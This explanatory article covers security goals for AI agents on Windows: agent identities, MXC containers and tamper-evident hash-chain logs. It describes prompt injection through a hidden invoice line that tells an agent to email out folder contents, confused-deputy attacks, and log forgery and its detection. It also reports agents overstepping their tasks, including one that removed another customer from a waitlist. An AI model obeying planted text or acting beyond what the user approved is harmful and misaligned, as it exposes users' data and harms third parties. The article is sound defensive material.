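# Non-repudiation, confidentiality and authorisation for AI agents in operating systems

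## What the three principles say and why agents need them

Non-repudiation, confidentiality and authorisation are three security goals that Microsoft set in October 2025 for AI agents on Windows. An agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions for a user, such as opening files, running commands or sending messages. Non-repudiation concerns who did something on the computer, confidentiality concerns how well private data stays protected while an agent handles it, and authorisation concerns who gave permission. Security engineers applied these ideas to people and ordinary programs long before today's AI agents existed. Agents make the goals harder to meet because an agent uses a person's files and accounts without being that person, and no developer wrote out its steps beforehand. This difficulty arises on any operating system, but Windows is convenient to study because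 Microsoft put its goals in writing.

### The wording and its history

Microsoft's support article *Experimental Agentic Features*, published online on 16 October 2025, sets out the three principles. The goal of non-repudiation is that all actions of an agent are "observable and distinguishable from those taken by a user". Under confidentiality, agents that "collect, aggregate or otherwise utilize" users' protected data must "meet or exceed the security and privacy standards of the data which they consume". Authorisation means that users approve "all queries for user data as well as actions taken".

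The standards in Microsoft's confidentiality principle are the rules that people and organisations set for data. For example, someone may restrict a folder to one account, encrypt a file, or label a document to forbid forwarding. An agent that reads such a file and writes a summary has copied part of its contents. Under Microsoft's wording, that copy needs protection at least as strict as the original's.

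Microsoft had already promised some of this five months earlier, in its May 2025 blog post *Securing the Model Context Protocol*. It said that sensitive actions on a user's behalf would be "auditable and transparent", that the user would control security-sensitive operations, and that programs serving agents would get only the privileges they needed. The post did not yet have a separate heading for confidentiality.

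Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), published on the same day as the support article, sets out four platform principles that are easy to confuse with the three goals: separate accounts for agents, limited privileges, signatures from a trusted source so that Windows can block a misbehaving agent, and a design that preserves privacy. Microsoft's *Preparing for what’s next* (2025), published on 18 November, repeats the four principles but not the three goals. The two lists are compatible because the principles mostly describe mechanisms that should produce the results described by the goals.

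Microsoft updated the support article twice. The update of 17 November 2025 covered the gradual release of Copilot Actions and the agent workspace to volunteer Windows testers. Copilot Actions is an agent that clicks, types and scrolls through a user's apps, and the agent workspace is a contained area in which such an agent runs. The update of 5 December added support for running connections to outside tools inside that workspace. Windows Central's *Microsoft just revealed how Windows 11 is evolving into an agentic OS*, written when the support article was new, quotes the goals in the same words as the December version, so they seem not to have changed. Microsoft was still building the controls to which the goals applied, and the whole feature was off by default.

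Microsoft's later announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), instead groups the company's plans for agents under containment, identity and manageability. It accompanied the general release on Windows 11 of a system that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. JC's *Microsoft transforma o Windows em plataforma para inteligência híbrida* (2026) reported the release in October. Identity covers much of the non-repudiation goal, and containment covers part of confidentiality. The newer scheme has no separate heading for the user's approval.

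### What ordinary access control checks

For example, a user might ask an agent to total March's invoices in the Documents folder and email the figure to an accountant. To do this, the agent has to take several steps the user didn't specify. It has to list the folder, decide which files are March invoices, open each one, pick out the amounts, add them up, find the accountant's address, and write and send a message.

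Windows, like other desktop systems, grants permissions to accounts. An account is the identity under which a person or program works on the machine. Each file and folder has an access control list that specifies which accounts may read, change or delete it. When a program tries to open a file, Windows checks the program's account against that list. A session is an account's logged-in environment, with its own desktop, clipboard and running programs. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains that running an agent in a separate session makes it harder for the agent to imitate the user's windows, inject keystrokes or read data from the user's clipboard.

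A program normally runs under the account of whoever starts it and inherits that person's rights, so a spreadsheet program that opens one invoice could also open the user's medical letters. Least privilege, an old rule in security engineering, limits a program to the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Desktop systems have followed this rule loosely, while phones are stricter. Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) announced phone-style prompts for Windows when apps try to access files, the camera or the microphone. Microsoft's stated reason was that users increasingly saw apps change their settings or install extra software without their knowledge.

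Inherited rights were tolerable for ordinary software because a developer had fixed its behaviour in advance. A user or an IT department could judge the program once, decide to trust it, and expect it to keep behaving in roughly the same way. Microsoft describes agent behaviour, by contrast, as "dynamic and often generated at runtime": for each request the model may write new code that reads files, acts on them and chains several operations together. A user who trusts an agent therefore still knows little about what it will do next.

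### How an agent goes wrong with valid permissions

An agent may misread the request. "March's invoices" could mean invoices dated or due in March, and the folder may hold drafts and duplicates. The address book may contain two accountants. The access control list won't stop the agent from opening the wrong file, because the agent has permission to open it.

An agent may also understand the request but go beyond it, which is overreach. Suppose one invoice is missing and the agent writes to the supplier to ask for it. That would help with the total, but the user did not ask the agent to contact the supplier and may not want it to. In a more serious example from Microsoft, a developer asks a coding agent to update a website, and the agent decides that the quickest way is to change the live server's configuration, which may break the site. In a real case that came to light in August 2026, according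 to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant in Australia reserved gym classes further ahead than the booking system was supposed to allow and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved that step, and the agent could not undo it. The person who lost the place had no part in the conversation, so a system that protects only the user's own data would not have protected them.

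Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in a file, web page or screen for instructions. For example, a dishonest supplier could add a line in tiny white type at the foot of an invoice, telling the agent to forward every document in the folder to a given address. The model receives both the user's request and the invoice's contents as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from data. If it obeys, it reads the files and sends the email using permissions it already has. The access control list allows this because it checks only whether the account may open each file. It cannot determine whether the user wanted the file opened for this purpose.

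Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone else uses its broad rights for their own purposes. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a hypothetical procurement agent. The organisation has given the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool and uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. Because the payments go through under a trusted identity, the logs look normal and the organisation discovers the attack late.

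In another scenario from the guidance, an organisation gives a maintenance agent wide write access so that it can install patches. A malicious insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to and nothing checks the rights of the person asking.

The guidance also warns against checking an agent's rights only at start-up, because an attacker who later takes over one of its tools can keep using the old "allow" decision. All these examples are scenarios, not incident reports, so they can't be used to estimate how often such attacks happen, but they do show why adding a log to an over-privileged agent is a poor substitute for reducing its privileges.

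### The common connection to tools

Many agents reach files, mail and other programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A small program called an MCP server offers capabilities such as searching files or sending a message, and the agent's software sends it structured requests. On Windows, Microsoft calls these servers agent connectors. In the invoice task, one connector might search the Documents folder and another send the email.

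MCP makes it easy to attach a tool, but it leaves most of the security to whoever builds the connection. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls it the de facto standard and lists gaps under each of Microsoft's three goals. Many implementations do not check who is calling, and those that do often fail to distinguish permission to read from permission to delete. Once a user has approved a server, it can often change what it does without new approval. Many implementations keep only a minimal log or none. The agency cites an MCP server for the code-hosting service GitHub. Users gave the server blanket access, and malicious or compromised tools could then read private code and publish it in public repositories.

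According to its documentation, MCP cannot enforce its security principles by itself. A lower layer has to enforce them, and the operating system is the obvious candidate because it already controls programs' access to files. Microsoft planned to route all MCP traffic on Windows through a trusted intermediary program that could apply policies, ask for consent and record what happened.

### The six supporting principles

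Below the three goals, Microsoft listed six more specific principles for how agents and Windows should behave. Some of the principles change how one reads the goals.

Containment comes first. Microsoft treats agents as autonomous entities that attackers can compromise like any user or program, so there must be a way to contain what they do. The boundary has to lie outside the agent, because an agent that has mistaken planted text for instructions cannot be trusted to restrain itself. Microsoft wrote in 2026 that "an agent cannot be its own security authority." A boundary that limited the agent to the invoices would keep it away from the payroll files even if it were hijacked.

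Agents must be able to produce records of their activities, and Windows should be able to verify those activities with a tamper-evident log, in which later changes or deletions leave a detectable trace. This verification matters because an agent's own report that it opened twelve invoices is only as dependable as the agent, whereas the operating system can record which files the agent actually opened.

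Microsoft also wants users to be able to supervise agents. Agents often follow plans with several steps, so users should be able to review and approve each plan and watch it run, and the agent must be able to stop and ask for a decision. In the invoice example, the user might see a short plan (read the March invoices, add the totals, send the sum to this address) and notice that the address is wrong.

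The list requires a strict form of least privilege. An agent must never have more rights than the user who started it, including administrative rights. Its privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", and it may access sensitive information such as card numbers only in contexts that the user has authorised. To total invoices, an agent needs permission to read a few files for a few minutes and to send one message. Permissions in the preview were much coarser, and an agent that needed files could get read and write access to six of the user's folders, including Documents and Pictures.

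The fifth principle, unusual for a desktop system, is that only the owner an agent acts for should have special access to it, not administrators or the system's built-in accounts. Administrators can normally reach almost everything on a Windows machine, and an agent makes that power more dangerous because whoever controls the agent can act in its owner's name. Yet companies need to oversee the agents on their computers, and Microsoft promised IT administrators tools to "manage and observe" what agents do. Microsoft has not clearly distinguished managing an agent from having special access to it.

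Under the last principle, Windows is to support agents in processing data only for clearly defined purposes, in keeping with Microsoft's privacy statement and its internal standard for responsible AI. For example, an agent that reads invoices to add them up should not also compile a profile of the user's suppliers. This is the weakest of the six principles, because Microsoft wrote only that Windows would "help" agents comply and specified no mechanism to stop an agent that did not.

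### Two phrases that allow more than one reading

In security, "non-repudiation" has an established meaning, which is proof that holds up even when someone has a reason to lie. Microsoft's version is weaker. One of the official US definitions in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *non-repudiation* is protection against "an individual falsely denying having performed a particular action". Another requires that a third party be able to verify that data are intact and came from the holder of a particular secret key.

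Suppose the accountant files a tax return with the wrong figure. The user blames the agent, and the agent's developer replies that the user must have changed the number before filing. Microsoft's wording requires only that the agent's actions be visible and distinguishable from the user's, which a log entry under a separate agent account would satisfy. That entry is enough for a user who wants to know what happened, but an outsider has less reason to accept it, because someone may have edited the log and the account name does not show who gave the instruction or whether a planted sentence prompted the action. "Attribution" would therefore describe Microsoft's stated goal more accurately than "non-repudiation". The principle on tamper-evident logs goes some way towards the classical meaning of non-repudiation, and techniques such as hash chains and digital signatures can go further.

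Attributing an action to an agent is easier when the agent has its own account and session, as it does in the agent workspace. According to Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, a coding agent runs in the user's own session, where Windows has to tag the agent's processes to tell them apart from the user's.

The authorisation goal, by contrast, is worded more strongly than Microsoft seems to have intended. It has users approve "all queries for user data as well as actions taken". Taken literally, this means an agent that adds up twelve March invoices and emails the total must prompt the user fifteen times: once to list the folder, twelve times to open the files, once to run the calculation and once to send the email. People who face many prompts may stop reading them.

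Microsoft's other statements suggest something looser. The supervision principle refers to approving a plan. In May 2025 Microsoft wanted users to approve each pairing of an agent application with a tool. In October it wrote that Copilot Actions "may request additional user approval" for sensitive actions or important decisions. Since the December 2025 update, the settings for each agent have let users choose whether to always allow access to the six folders, be asked every time or never allow it. Users who choose to always allow access approve all later queries in advance. By October 2026 users could also let the Copilot app's Cowork feature act automatically, as the forum tutorial *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* (2026) explains.

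These statements fit far better with a reading in which the user approves the plan and then any sensitive step than with the literal reading. But someone or something must then decide which steps are sensitive, a difficulty the literal reading avoids. Sending the accountant a total may seem routine, but sending the invoices themselves may not. If the agent decides, then an agent that has just mistaken a line in an invoice for an instruction also decides whether to ask the user before following it.

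## Giving the agent an identity of its own

An operating system must be able to tell an agent from its user before it can limit the agent, record its actions or ask the user to approve them. Attributing an action requires a link from the action to the agent that performed it and another from that agent to the person it acted for. Designers have four main options, most of which supply only one of these links.

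### Four ways to identify an agent

The simplest option is to run the agent under the user's own account, which takes no setup and breaks no existing software. However, the logs may not show whether the user or the agent opened a file. Windows does not normally record every file that a program opens, so an administrator first has to switch on file auditing and choose which folders to watch. When the invoice agent then opens a March invoice, Windows logs the user's account, the logon session, the file and the program. The program's name may help identify the agent, but agents often work through general tools such as Python or PowerShell, which the user may run too. Running the agent as the user is adequate if the agent reads low-risk material while the user watches and nobody will later need to prove who did what.

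If the agent has a local account, one that exists only on that computer, the same log entry shows the agent's name. This takes more effort because the agent cannot open the user's private files until someone shares them, it lacks any apps installed only for the user, and a program has to create the account and later remove it. The separation also applies only on that computer. If the agent emails the invoice total through the user's mailbox, it logs in as the user, so the mail server's log shows the user's name. A local account is a sensible choice for an agent on a home computer, or for any agent that mostly handles local files.

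An organisation can instead register the agent in its central directory, such as Microsoft's Entra, which holds its employees' accounts. The agent then has the same identity on every machine and service that uses the directory, so it can be identified in the log of a company file server, and an administrator can disable it everywhere at once. *Windows 365 for Agents* (Marcussen, 2026) describes a preview feature of this kind for companies with old systems that software cannot easily connect to, such as a file share full of contracts. An agent borrows a cloud-hosted PC from a pool, uses its own identity to reach the company's internal application, and returns the PC, which the service then resets. This kind of identity requires a directory and people to run it, which a home user doesn't have. It suits agents that work unattended or for a whole department, but it does not by itself show who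 requested a particular job.

A delegated credential identifies both the user and the agent acting for them. It is usually a token, a short signed piece of data that a program presents to an online service in place of a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines a format in which one field identifies the person and another, called "act", identifies the program acting for that person. The standard distinguishes this from impersonation, in which the token identifies only the person and the service cannot detect that a program is involved. With a delegated token, a mail service could record that the invoice agent sent a message for a particular user.

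However, every service has to read the extra field and write it into its log. Windows file permissions refer to accounts, so the token has no effect when the agent opens an invoice on the local disk. Delegated credentials are therefore most useful for agents that act for many people through online services. A designer can combine the options, for example by giving the invoice agent a local account for the Documents folder and a delegated token for the mailbox.

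### Agent accounts and the agent workspace

Windows first offered local accounts for agents in the 2025 preview of the agent workspace. An administrator turns on the feature for everyone who uses the computer. Windows can then create an account for each agent and start a separate session for it, so the user can carry on working. Microsoft chose a session because it uses fewer resources than a full virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. When the user gives an agent access to a folder, Windows records this in the folder's access control settings, where anyone who can read the settings can see it. Other agents do not automatically get the same access.

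Agent connectors also need to run under an account other than the user's, because the connector opens the files in the invoice example. If it ran under the user's account, the log would name the user for every invoice, even though the agent had its own account. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, Windows by default runs the connectors in its registry in a separate session under a separate agent account.

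Although the preview kept the accounts separate, an agent account could still use every app available to all users and open any folder that all logged-in users could open. Microsoft planned stricter rules for later releases.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) let a developer write a policy that lists what a program may reach and choose a type of container as its boundary. MXC translates the policy into restrictions that the operating system enforces, though some modes only record violations. Microsoft released a preview in June 2026 and made the system generally available on 7 October.

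The lightest type is the process container, which restricts a single program inside the user's own environment. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) traces how it works in the source code that Microsoft published in June. In the common version, Windows derives a security identifier from the container's name, creates the program in a suspended state, and attaches the restrictions before the program executes its first instruction. A process container starts quickly, which matters for a coding agent that may run hundreds of short commands. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent uses one for the code that its model generates.

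A session container creates a new user for the agent. In the June code, the app registers itself with Windows and asks for a new agent user, and Windows picks the account name. MXC then shares the requested folders with that user, starts a session and runs the program in it. When the work is finished, MXC stops the session and removes the user. The June preview supported only sessions without an interactive desktop. By October, according to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, session containers had their own graphical environment, so agents could operate ordinary apps in them.

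Windows can run Linux containers through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), and these suit agents built around Linux development tools. The containers add little to attribution on their own, because Linux programs in WSL normally access Windows files with the rights of the Windows user who started them. A company can recover some of the detail with Microsoft's security product Defender for Endpoint. Help Net Security's *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (2026) reports that the product can show a container's process, file and network activity and link that activity to the Windows computer.

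The experimental micro-VM is a very small virtual machine. It is mainly meant to make escape harder, since the code inside must break through a boundary that the processor helps to enforce. Microsoft recommends micro-VMs for sensitive data and untrusted code. According to the third-party notes *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, the documentation for one version claims a start-up time of about 100 milliseconds and memory use of about 100 megabytes.

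### Why a session container separates agent from user more clearly

A program in a process container still runs under the user's account. Windows attaches the container's identifier as a second identity and allows access only if both the user and the container have permission. This works well as a restriction, but an ordinary file-audit entry still records the user's account.

Suppose the user opens an invoice in Excel at 10:02 and a Python script written by the agent changes it at 10:03. Both log entries carry the user's name. To tell them apart, an investigator needs another record showing that the Python process belonged to the agent. Microsoft's tags for agent processes could provide this, if the tag appears in the log the investigator is reading. With a session container, the 10:03 entry has a different account and logon session, so the investigator can see from that entry alone that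 the user's account did not make the change.

The agent's main program often runs outside the process container. A coding agent, for example, may run only the commands it generates inside the container. The main program therefore acts as the user. If it can also control the screen, it could press keys in the user's mail program to send a message, and the log would correctly show that the mail program sent it under the user's account. An agent in a separate session can't reach the user's desktop in this way.

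The two containers also differ in what the agent can obtain by accident. Holmwood explains that the session container's boundary is the Windows account, so Windows by default denies the agent access to the user's profile, personal registry settings, protected secrets and login token. The login token is especially important for attribution because an agent that obtained it could act under the user's name. Holmwood could not determine what privileges the new agent account had because the component that sets them had still not been released in June.

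Windows derives a process container's identifier from the container's name, so an agent keeps the same identifier from one run to the next. The session container in the June code gets a new user each time, so an investigator following one agent over a month has to connect many accounts. But two agents in process containers may end up with the same identifier if their developers choose the same container name.

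For an agent that runs short pieces of code while a developer watches, the speed of a process container probably outweighs its weaker attribution. The invoice agent works in the background on records that the user also edits, so a session container is the better choice for it.

### What had shipped by December 2026

In June, Microsoft's project page listed session isolation as experimental and available only on a test build of Windows, and warned that no MXC profile should be considered a security boundary. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* records that Microsoft removed this warning on 6 October, the day before the first stable release, without changing the containers at that point. The notes therefore advise treating MXC as protection against accidents, not against a determined attacker. Clubic says the October release covers process, session and Linux containers, while micro-VMs remain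 experimental.

MXC protects only agents whose developers have added support for it. GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex supported it at release, and Anthropic's Claude Code was due to follow. An agent without this support still runs as the user unless someone sets up a separate account for it.

Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reported that two features for organisations were missing in October and would come later: the Entra identities that separate an agent's activity from an employee's, and the policies in Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices. The Intune policies had begun to arrive by 17 November, when Microsoft (2026) wrote in *What's new in Microsoft Intune at Microsoft Ignite* that Intune "is rolling out" limits on file and network access for supported agents in MXC containers. Burgerhout (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, a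 summary of that week's announcements, lists the process container controls as a preview.

The availability of Entra identities depends on where the agent runs. Microsoft (2026) announced in *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* that each connected agent on other companies' cloud platforms, such as Salesforce and Google Vertex AI, would automatically receive one. The feature was in preview, and Microsoft expected to finish rolling it out in December.

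For agents on employees' own computers, the same announcement lists agent-specific identity among the new capabilities, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* reports that Microsoft is extending Entra to them. But Microsoft's undated developer page still uses the future tense, stating that Entra "will help distinguish agent actions from human actions". So in early December 2026, a company could use separate local accounts through session containers, but it had good reason to test Entra attribution on its own machines before relying on it.

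Microsoft also increased the number of agent types it can discover on company computers to 60. Discovery shows, for example, that Claude Code is on a laptop, but not whether Claude Code or the laptop's owner changed a given file.

### Linux and macOS

Linux can record both links in one log entry. Its audit system keeps a login ID for each process alongside the account the process currently runs under. Linux sets the login ID when a person logs in, and every program the person starts inherits it. The ID stays the same when the person switches accounts with the commands su or sudo.

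What an audit entry reveals about an agent depends on how the agent is started. If the user launches the invoice agent directly from the command line, the login ID and the current account are both the user's. Only the program's name and process number then distinguish the entry from one for a file the user opened. If the user instead launches the agent through sudo under an account called invoice-agent, the login ID remains the user's but the current account is invoice-agent. A single entry then identifies both the agent and the person who started it, which the ordinary Windows file-audit entry does not do.

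This works less well for an agent that runs permanently in the background. Linux normally starts such a service without anyone logging in, so the login ID is only a placeholder. If five employees send requests to the service, the system log cannot show whose request led the service to open which file. A program with enough privileges can also change a login ID unless an administrator has locked it.

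macOS has a similar login ID, but since macOS 14, released in 2023, Apple has switched off the traditional audit log by default. Apple directs makers of security software to its Endpoint Security interface, which reports a program's code signature as well as its user. A signature identifies an agent that has its own signed app. It is less useful for an agent that runs scripts through a shared copy of Python, because the signature then belongs to Python.

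MXC does not remove these differences. Its process containers run on all three systems, using the sandbox tools Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, but its session containers exist only on Windows. A Linux or Mac developer who wants a separate account for the agent must set one up by other means.

### From the agent to a responsible person

An account called invoice-agent does not show who is answerable for it. Organisations often assign a sponsor, a person who is responsible for the agent and can decide whether to keep it. The sponsor may be different from the person who requested a job. If a finance manager sponsors the invoice agent and an accountant asks it for March's total, a complete record needs both names.

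Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for registering agents in its directory, gives an agent an identity separate from those of the people who use or sponsor it. According to Microsoft's documentation, an agent can act on behalf of a user, operate as an autonomous application, or act as a user itself through a special kind of user account. Microsoft created this kind of account for systems that accept only users, and describes an agent that has one as a digital worker.

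The three arrangements produce different records. An agent that totals invoices on the accountant's behalf can use a credential that names the accountant. If the same agent runs every Friday as an autonomous application, nobody requests each run, and the sponsor is the nearest responsible person. An agent with its own user account appears to other systems much like an employee. If a log lists only that account, an investigator can trace an action to the agent but not to a person, so the organisation has to keep the sponsor's name in its directory and update it when the sponsor leaves.

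The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends that every meaningful action be traceable to the agent, the person or system that initiated it, the authorisation in force at the time, and the environment in which it ran. An Entra identity identifies the agent, but the other three have to come from the request, the permission system and the container.

According to Strata Identity's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026), only 28% of respondents said their organisations could trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The figure comes from *Securing Autonomous AI Agents*, a survey report that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in February. The news article *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges* describes the same result as 28% being able to reliably trace agents to an initiating "system or human". If the article's wording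 is closer to the survey question, some of those traces may end at a scheduled job, and fewer than 28% of organisations can always reach a person.

Strata Identity, which commissioned the survey, sells identity management software, so it benefits from alarming results. The respondents also rated themselves without having to trace a real action. They may well have overestimated what their logs could prove, in which case the true figure is even lower. But "in all environments" is a demanding standard, and an organisation that fails it may still be able to trace most of its agents. The survey supports the claim that sponsor tracing is patchy, but it doesn't measure how often investigations fail.

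### Shared accounts, chains of agents and leftovers

Shared accounts break the link between an action and a particular agent. If three agents log in as finance-bot and one changes a payment, the log shows only finance-bot. Strata Identity's survey found that 35% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents and 43% used usernames and passwords. A separate survey commissioned by the security company Aembit found that 43% relied on shared or generic service accounts. In 31% of organisations, agents sometimes ran under a human user's identity, according to Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026).

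Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports the best-known result of the Aembit survey, that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. Security Point Break gives the wording as cannot "very clearly" distinguish, so the 68% may include organisations that can usually tell the two apart.

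When one agent starts another, the log may not distinguish between them. Suppose the invoice agent starts a helper to look up the accountant's address. The helper normally inherits the invoice agent's account, so if it opens the wrong file, the access is logged under that account. Giving each helper a separate account would solve this on one machine, but there would be many more accounts to manage. If the helper is already running when the invoice agent sends it a request, it does not inherit the invoice agent's account, because it keeps the identity with which it started.

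A delegated credential can record the chain across that gap. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* allows one "act" field inside another, so a token can show that the address helper is acting, that the invoice agent acted before it, and that both are working for the accountant. Under the standard, a service may base its access decision on the person and the current actor, but the earlier actors are for information only. The token helps an investigator reconstruct what happened, but a service that follows the standard cannot refuse the helper merely because an untrusted agent appears earlier in the chain.

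Accounts can also remain after the agents that used them have stopped. In the 2025 Windows preview, some company computers kept management profiles for agent accounts after the user had closed Copilot. The leftover folders appeared beside those of ordinary users, typically with names ending in a dollar sign. Microsoft acknowledged the fault and was working on a fix. MXC's session containers have an explicit removal step, but an app that crashes before that step could leave an account behind, so a careful designer would also search for abandoned accounts at the next start.

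Cloud identities last longer and can do more damage if forgotten. An unused agent identity that still has access to the finance system gives an attacker a way in. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 82% of enterprises had agents they had not known about, and the alliance found continuing gaps in how organisations retire agents. Microsoft is working on a partial remedy. Gerke reports in *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle* that a public preview of Entra automates the management of an agent's identity, from creation through permission changes to removal.

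Deleting accounts promptly also makes it harder to attribute actions to an agent. After Windows deletes a session container's account, old log entries still carry the account's generated name and identifier, but nobody can look up what they belonged to. Before deleting the account, the system needs to save which agent used it, when, and for which person.

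## Keeping a record that can settle a dispute

A log entry, including a note of which agent used a deleted account, is useful only if nobody has changed it since it was written. A separate account lets Windows record the agent's name beside an action, but the name does not show that the entry is unchanged or that no entries are missing. In the dispute over the wrong figure in a tax return, the user, the accountant and the agent's developer may each want the log to show something different, and some of them may be able to alter it.

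### Four levels of evidence

To make an agent's actions visible, its software only has to display or store them, for example in a progress window or an activity list. This is enough for a user who wants to stop a task halfway through.

Attribution requires each entry to identify the agent and the person it acted for. Agent accounts and delegated credentials supply those names.

A tamper-evident record lets someone detect later edits and deletions. It needs mathematical links between the entries, or a copy that whoever edits the record cannot reach. An attacker can still destroy the record, but someone can detect that this has happened.

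In the classical sense of non-repudiation, an action is undeniable if an outsider can verify who did what, and in what order, without trusting anyone involved in the dispute. The evidence must therefore depend on something no party controls, such as a signing key held elsewhere. The agent must also be unable to act without leaving an entry in the record.

Microsoft's stated goal covers visibility and attribution, and its supporting principle on logs adds tamper evidence. In *Preparing for what's next*, Microsoft (2025) told administrators that they could observe agent accounts with familiar event log tools. But Zhang points out in *Right to History* (2026) that ordinary Windows event tracing has no cryptographic protection against edits. A company that needs tamper evidence should not assume that the event log provides it.

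### A formal definition

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) precisely defines non-repudiation for agents. The paper is mainly about making researchers prove that published numbers came from a real run, but it extends the idea to agents that act for users.

The operator first decides which kinds of action the record must cover, such as tool calls, file writes, messages and the starting of helper agents. Keita and Homan call this choice the designation, *D*. For every designated action the agent carries out, the record must contain an entry that binds together:

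- the identity of the agent that performed the action
- the inputs and outputs observed at the time
- the action's position in the order of the session.

After the session, nobody, including the agent and its operator, should be able to deny or alter any of these without a verifier rejecting the record and locating the altered entry.

The guarantee covers only what *D* covers. If *D* includes messages but not file reads, a system can satisfy the definition and still have no evidence that the invoice agent opened the payroll file. Keita and Homan put *D* in a signed opening entry, so the operator cannot narrow it after something goes wrong.

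The definition concerns what the system logged, not whether someone can repeat the run. A model may respond differently to the same request, partly because the hardware does not reproduce its calculations bit for bit. If the user reruns the invoice task in May and the agent picks the right accountant, that does not prove it picked the right one in March. A genuine entry can still mislead. If the mail program reported "sent" and the message then got lost, the correct entry is still "sent".

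The record must also be complete. Keita and Homan say that a record is complete by construction if no designated action can take effect before the system has committed an entry for it. Telling the agent to keep a log does not qualify, because a bug or a dishonest operator could bypass the logging. Their software, K-Veritas, places a recording hook at the point where the agent calls its tools.

With this order, the log entry for an email cannot include the result, because the result does not exist until the email has been sent. A designer can solve this with two entries, one for the request and a later one for the result. If the computer crashes between them, the log holds a request without a result, and an investigator has to check the mail server to find out whether the email was sent.

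The definition also covers several agents working at once. If the invoice agent starts a helper to look up the accountant's address, the helper's entries name both the helper and the invoice agent. Two helpers working in parallel have no single order, so the record needs to preserve only the order that did exist, such as a helper starting after the entry that records its creation. A verifier can then detect an attempt to reassign an action from one agent to another.

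### The invoice task as a hash chain

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code. The same data always give the same code, even a tiny change gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a code. Most of the systems below use SHA-256.

In a hash chain, the software calculates a code for each entry from the entry's contents and the previous code. In Keita and Homan's version, the link for entry *j* is

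ℓⱼ = Hash(eⱼ ‖ ℓⱼ₋₁)

where eⱼ is the entry, ℓⱼ₋₁ is the previous link and ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. The chain starts from ℓ₀, the hash of the signed opening entry. When the session ends, an outside service signs the last link.

Suppose the invoice agent reads one more file than it should. The log below groups all its file reads into one entry and uses invented four-character codes in place of real SHA-256 codes, which have 64 characters.

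| Entry | Action | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Start session for the user; log all file, calculation and email actions | ℓ₀ = 7c1e |
| 1 | List the Documents folder | ℓ₁ = a94b |
| 2 | Read twelve March invoices and payroll.xlsx | ℓ₂ = 03d7 |
| 3 | Add twelve amounts, total 8,460 | ℓ₃ = e5f2 |
| 4 | Email the total to the accountant | ℓ₄ = 51c8, signed |

To hide the payroll access, someone deletes "and payroll.xlsx" from entry 2. The verifier starts at the opening entry and recalculates each link. Entry 1 passes. For entry 2, the verifier hashes the shortened text together with a94b and gets b860. The stored link is 03d7, so the check fails at entry 2.

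A more careful forger also replaces the stored 03d7 with b860. Entry 2 now passes, but the verifier uses b860 to recalculate entry 3, gets 2f19 instead of the logged e5f2, and reports a failure there.

The forger could also recalculate every later link. All four entries would then be consistent, and the last link would be, say, 9d04. The signature check would still fail, because the outside service signed 51c8. The verifier would know that someone changed the log but not where, and the definition requires locating the altered entry. If the service signs every entry instead of only the last link, the forger cannot produce a valid signature for the new entry 2, and the verifier can locate the change again.

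Some systems also report what kind of damage they find. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions on a separate machine, numbers each row and includes that number in the hash. Its verifier distinguishes a row whose contents do not match its hash, a row that does not match its predecessor, and a gap in the numbering, such as the one left by deleting row 2.

### What a chain alone misses

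If the forger removes entry 4, the first three entries still form a valid chain, and the email disappears from the record. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) found this weakness when they tested their own log. The log detected altered entries but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. A signed closing entry solves the problem for a finished session. But a crashed session has no closing entry, so a forger could shorten a log and pretend the session crashed. Sending the latest link to an outside service every few minutes limits how much the forger can remove.

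Anyone who can write to the whole log can also replace it. Hash functions require no secret, so a forger can invent four new entries and calculate valid links for them. Signatures prevent this only if the forger lacks the signing key. Nguyen and Husain note that someone who held the organisation's logging key could build an alternative history that passed every check.

External anchoring protects against this by placing a copy of the latest link where the forger cannot change it. In *aiAuthZ*, an operator can send the copy to storage that blocks deletion or to a public append-only log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain for the same purpose and keeps the sensitive records off it. Each link commits to the whole history before it, so anchoring needs very little storage. However, the forger can still rewrite any records added after the last anchor. An anchor also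 shows only that the log existed in a particular form at a particular time, not that its contents were true.

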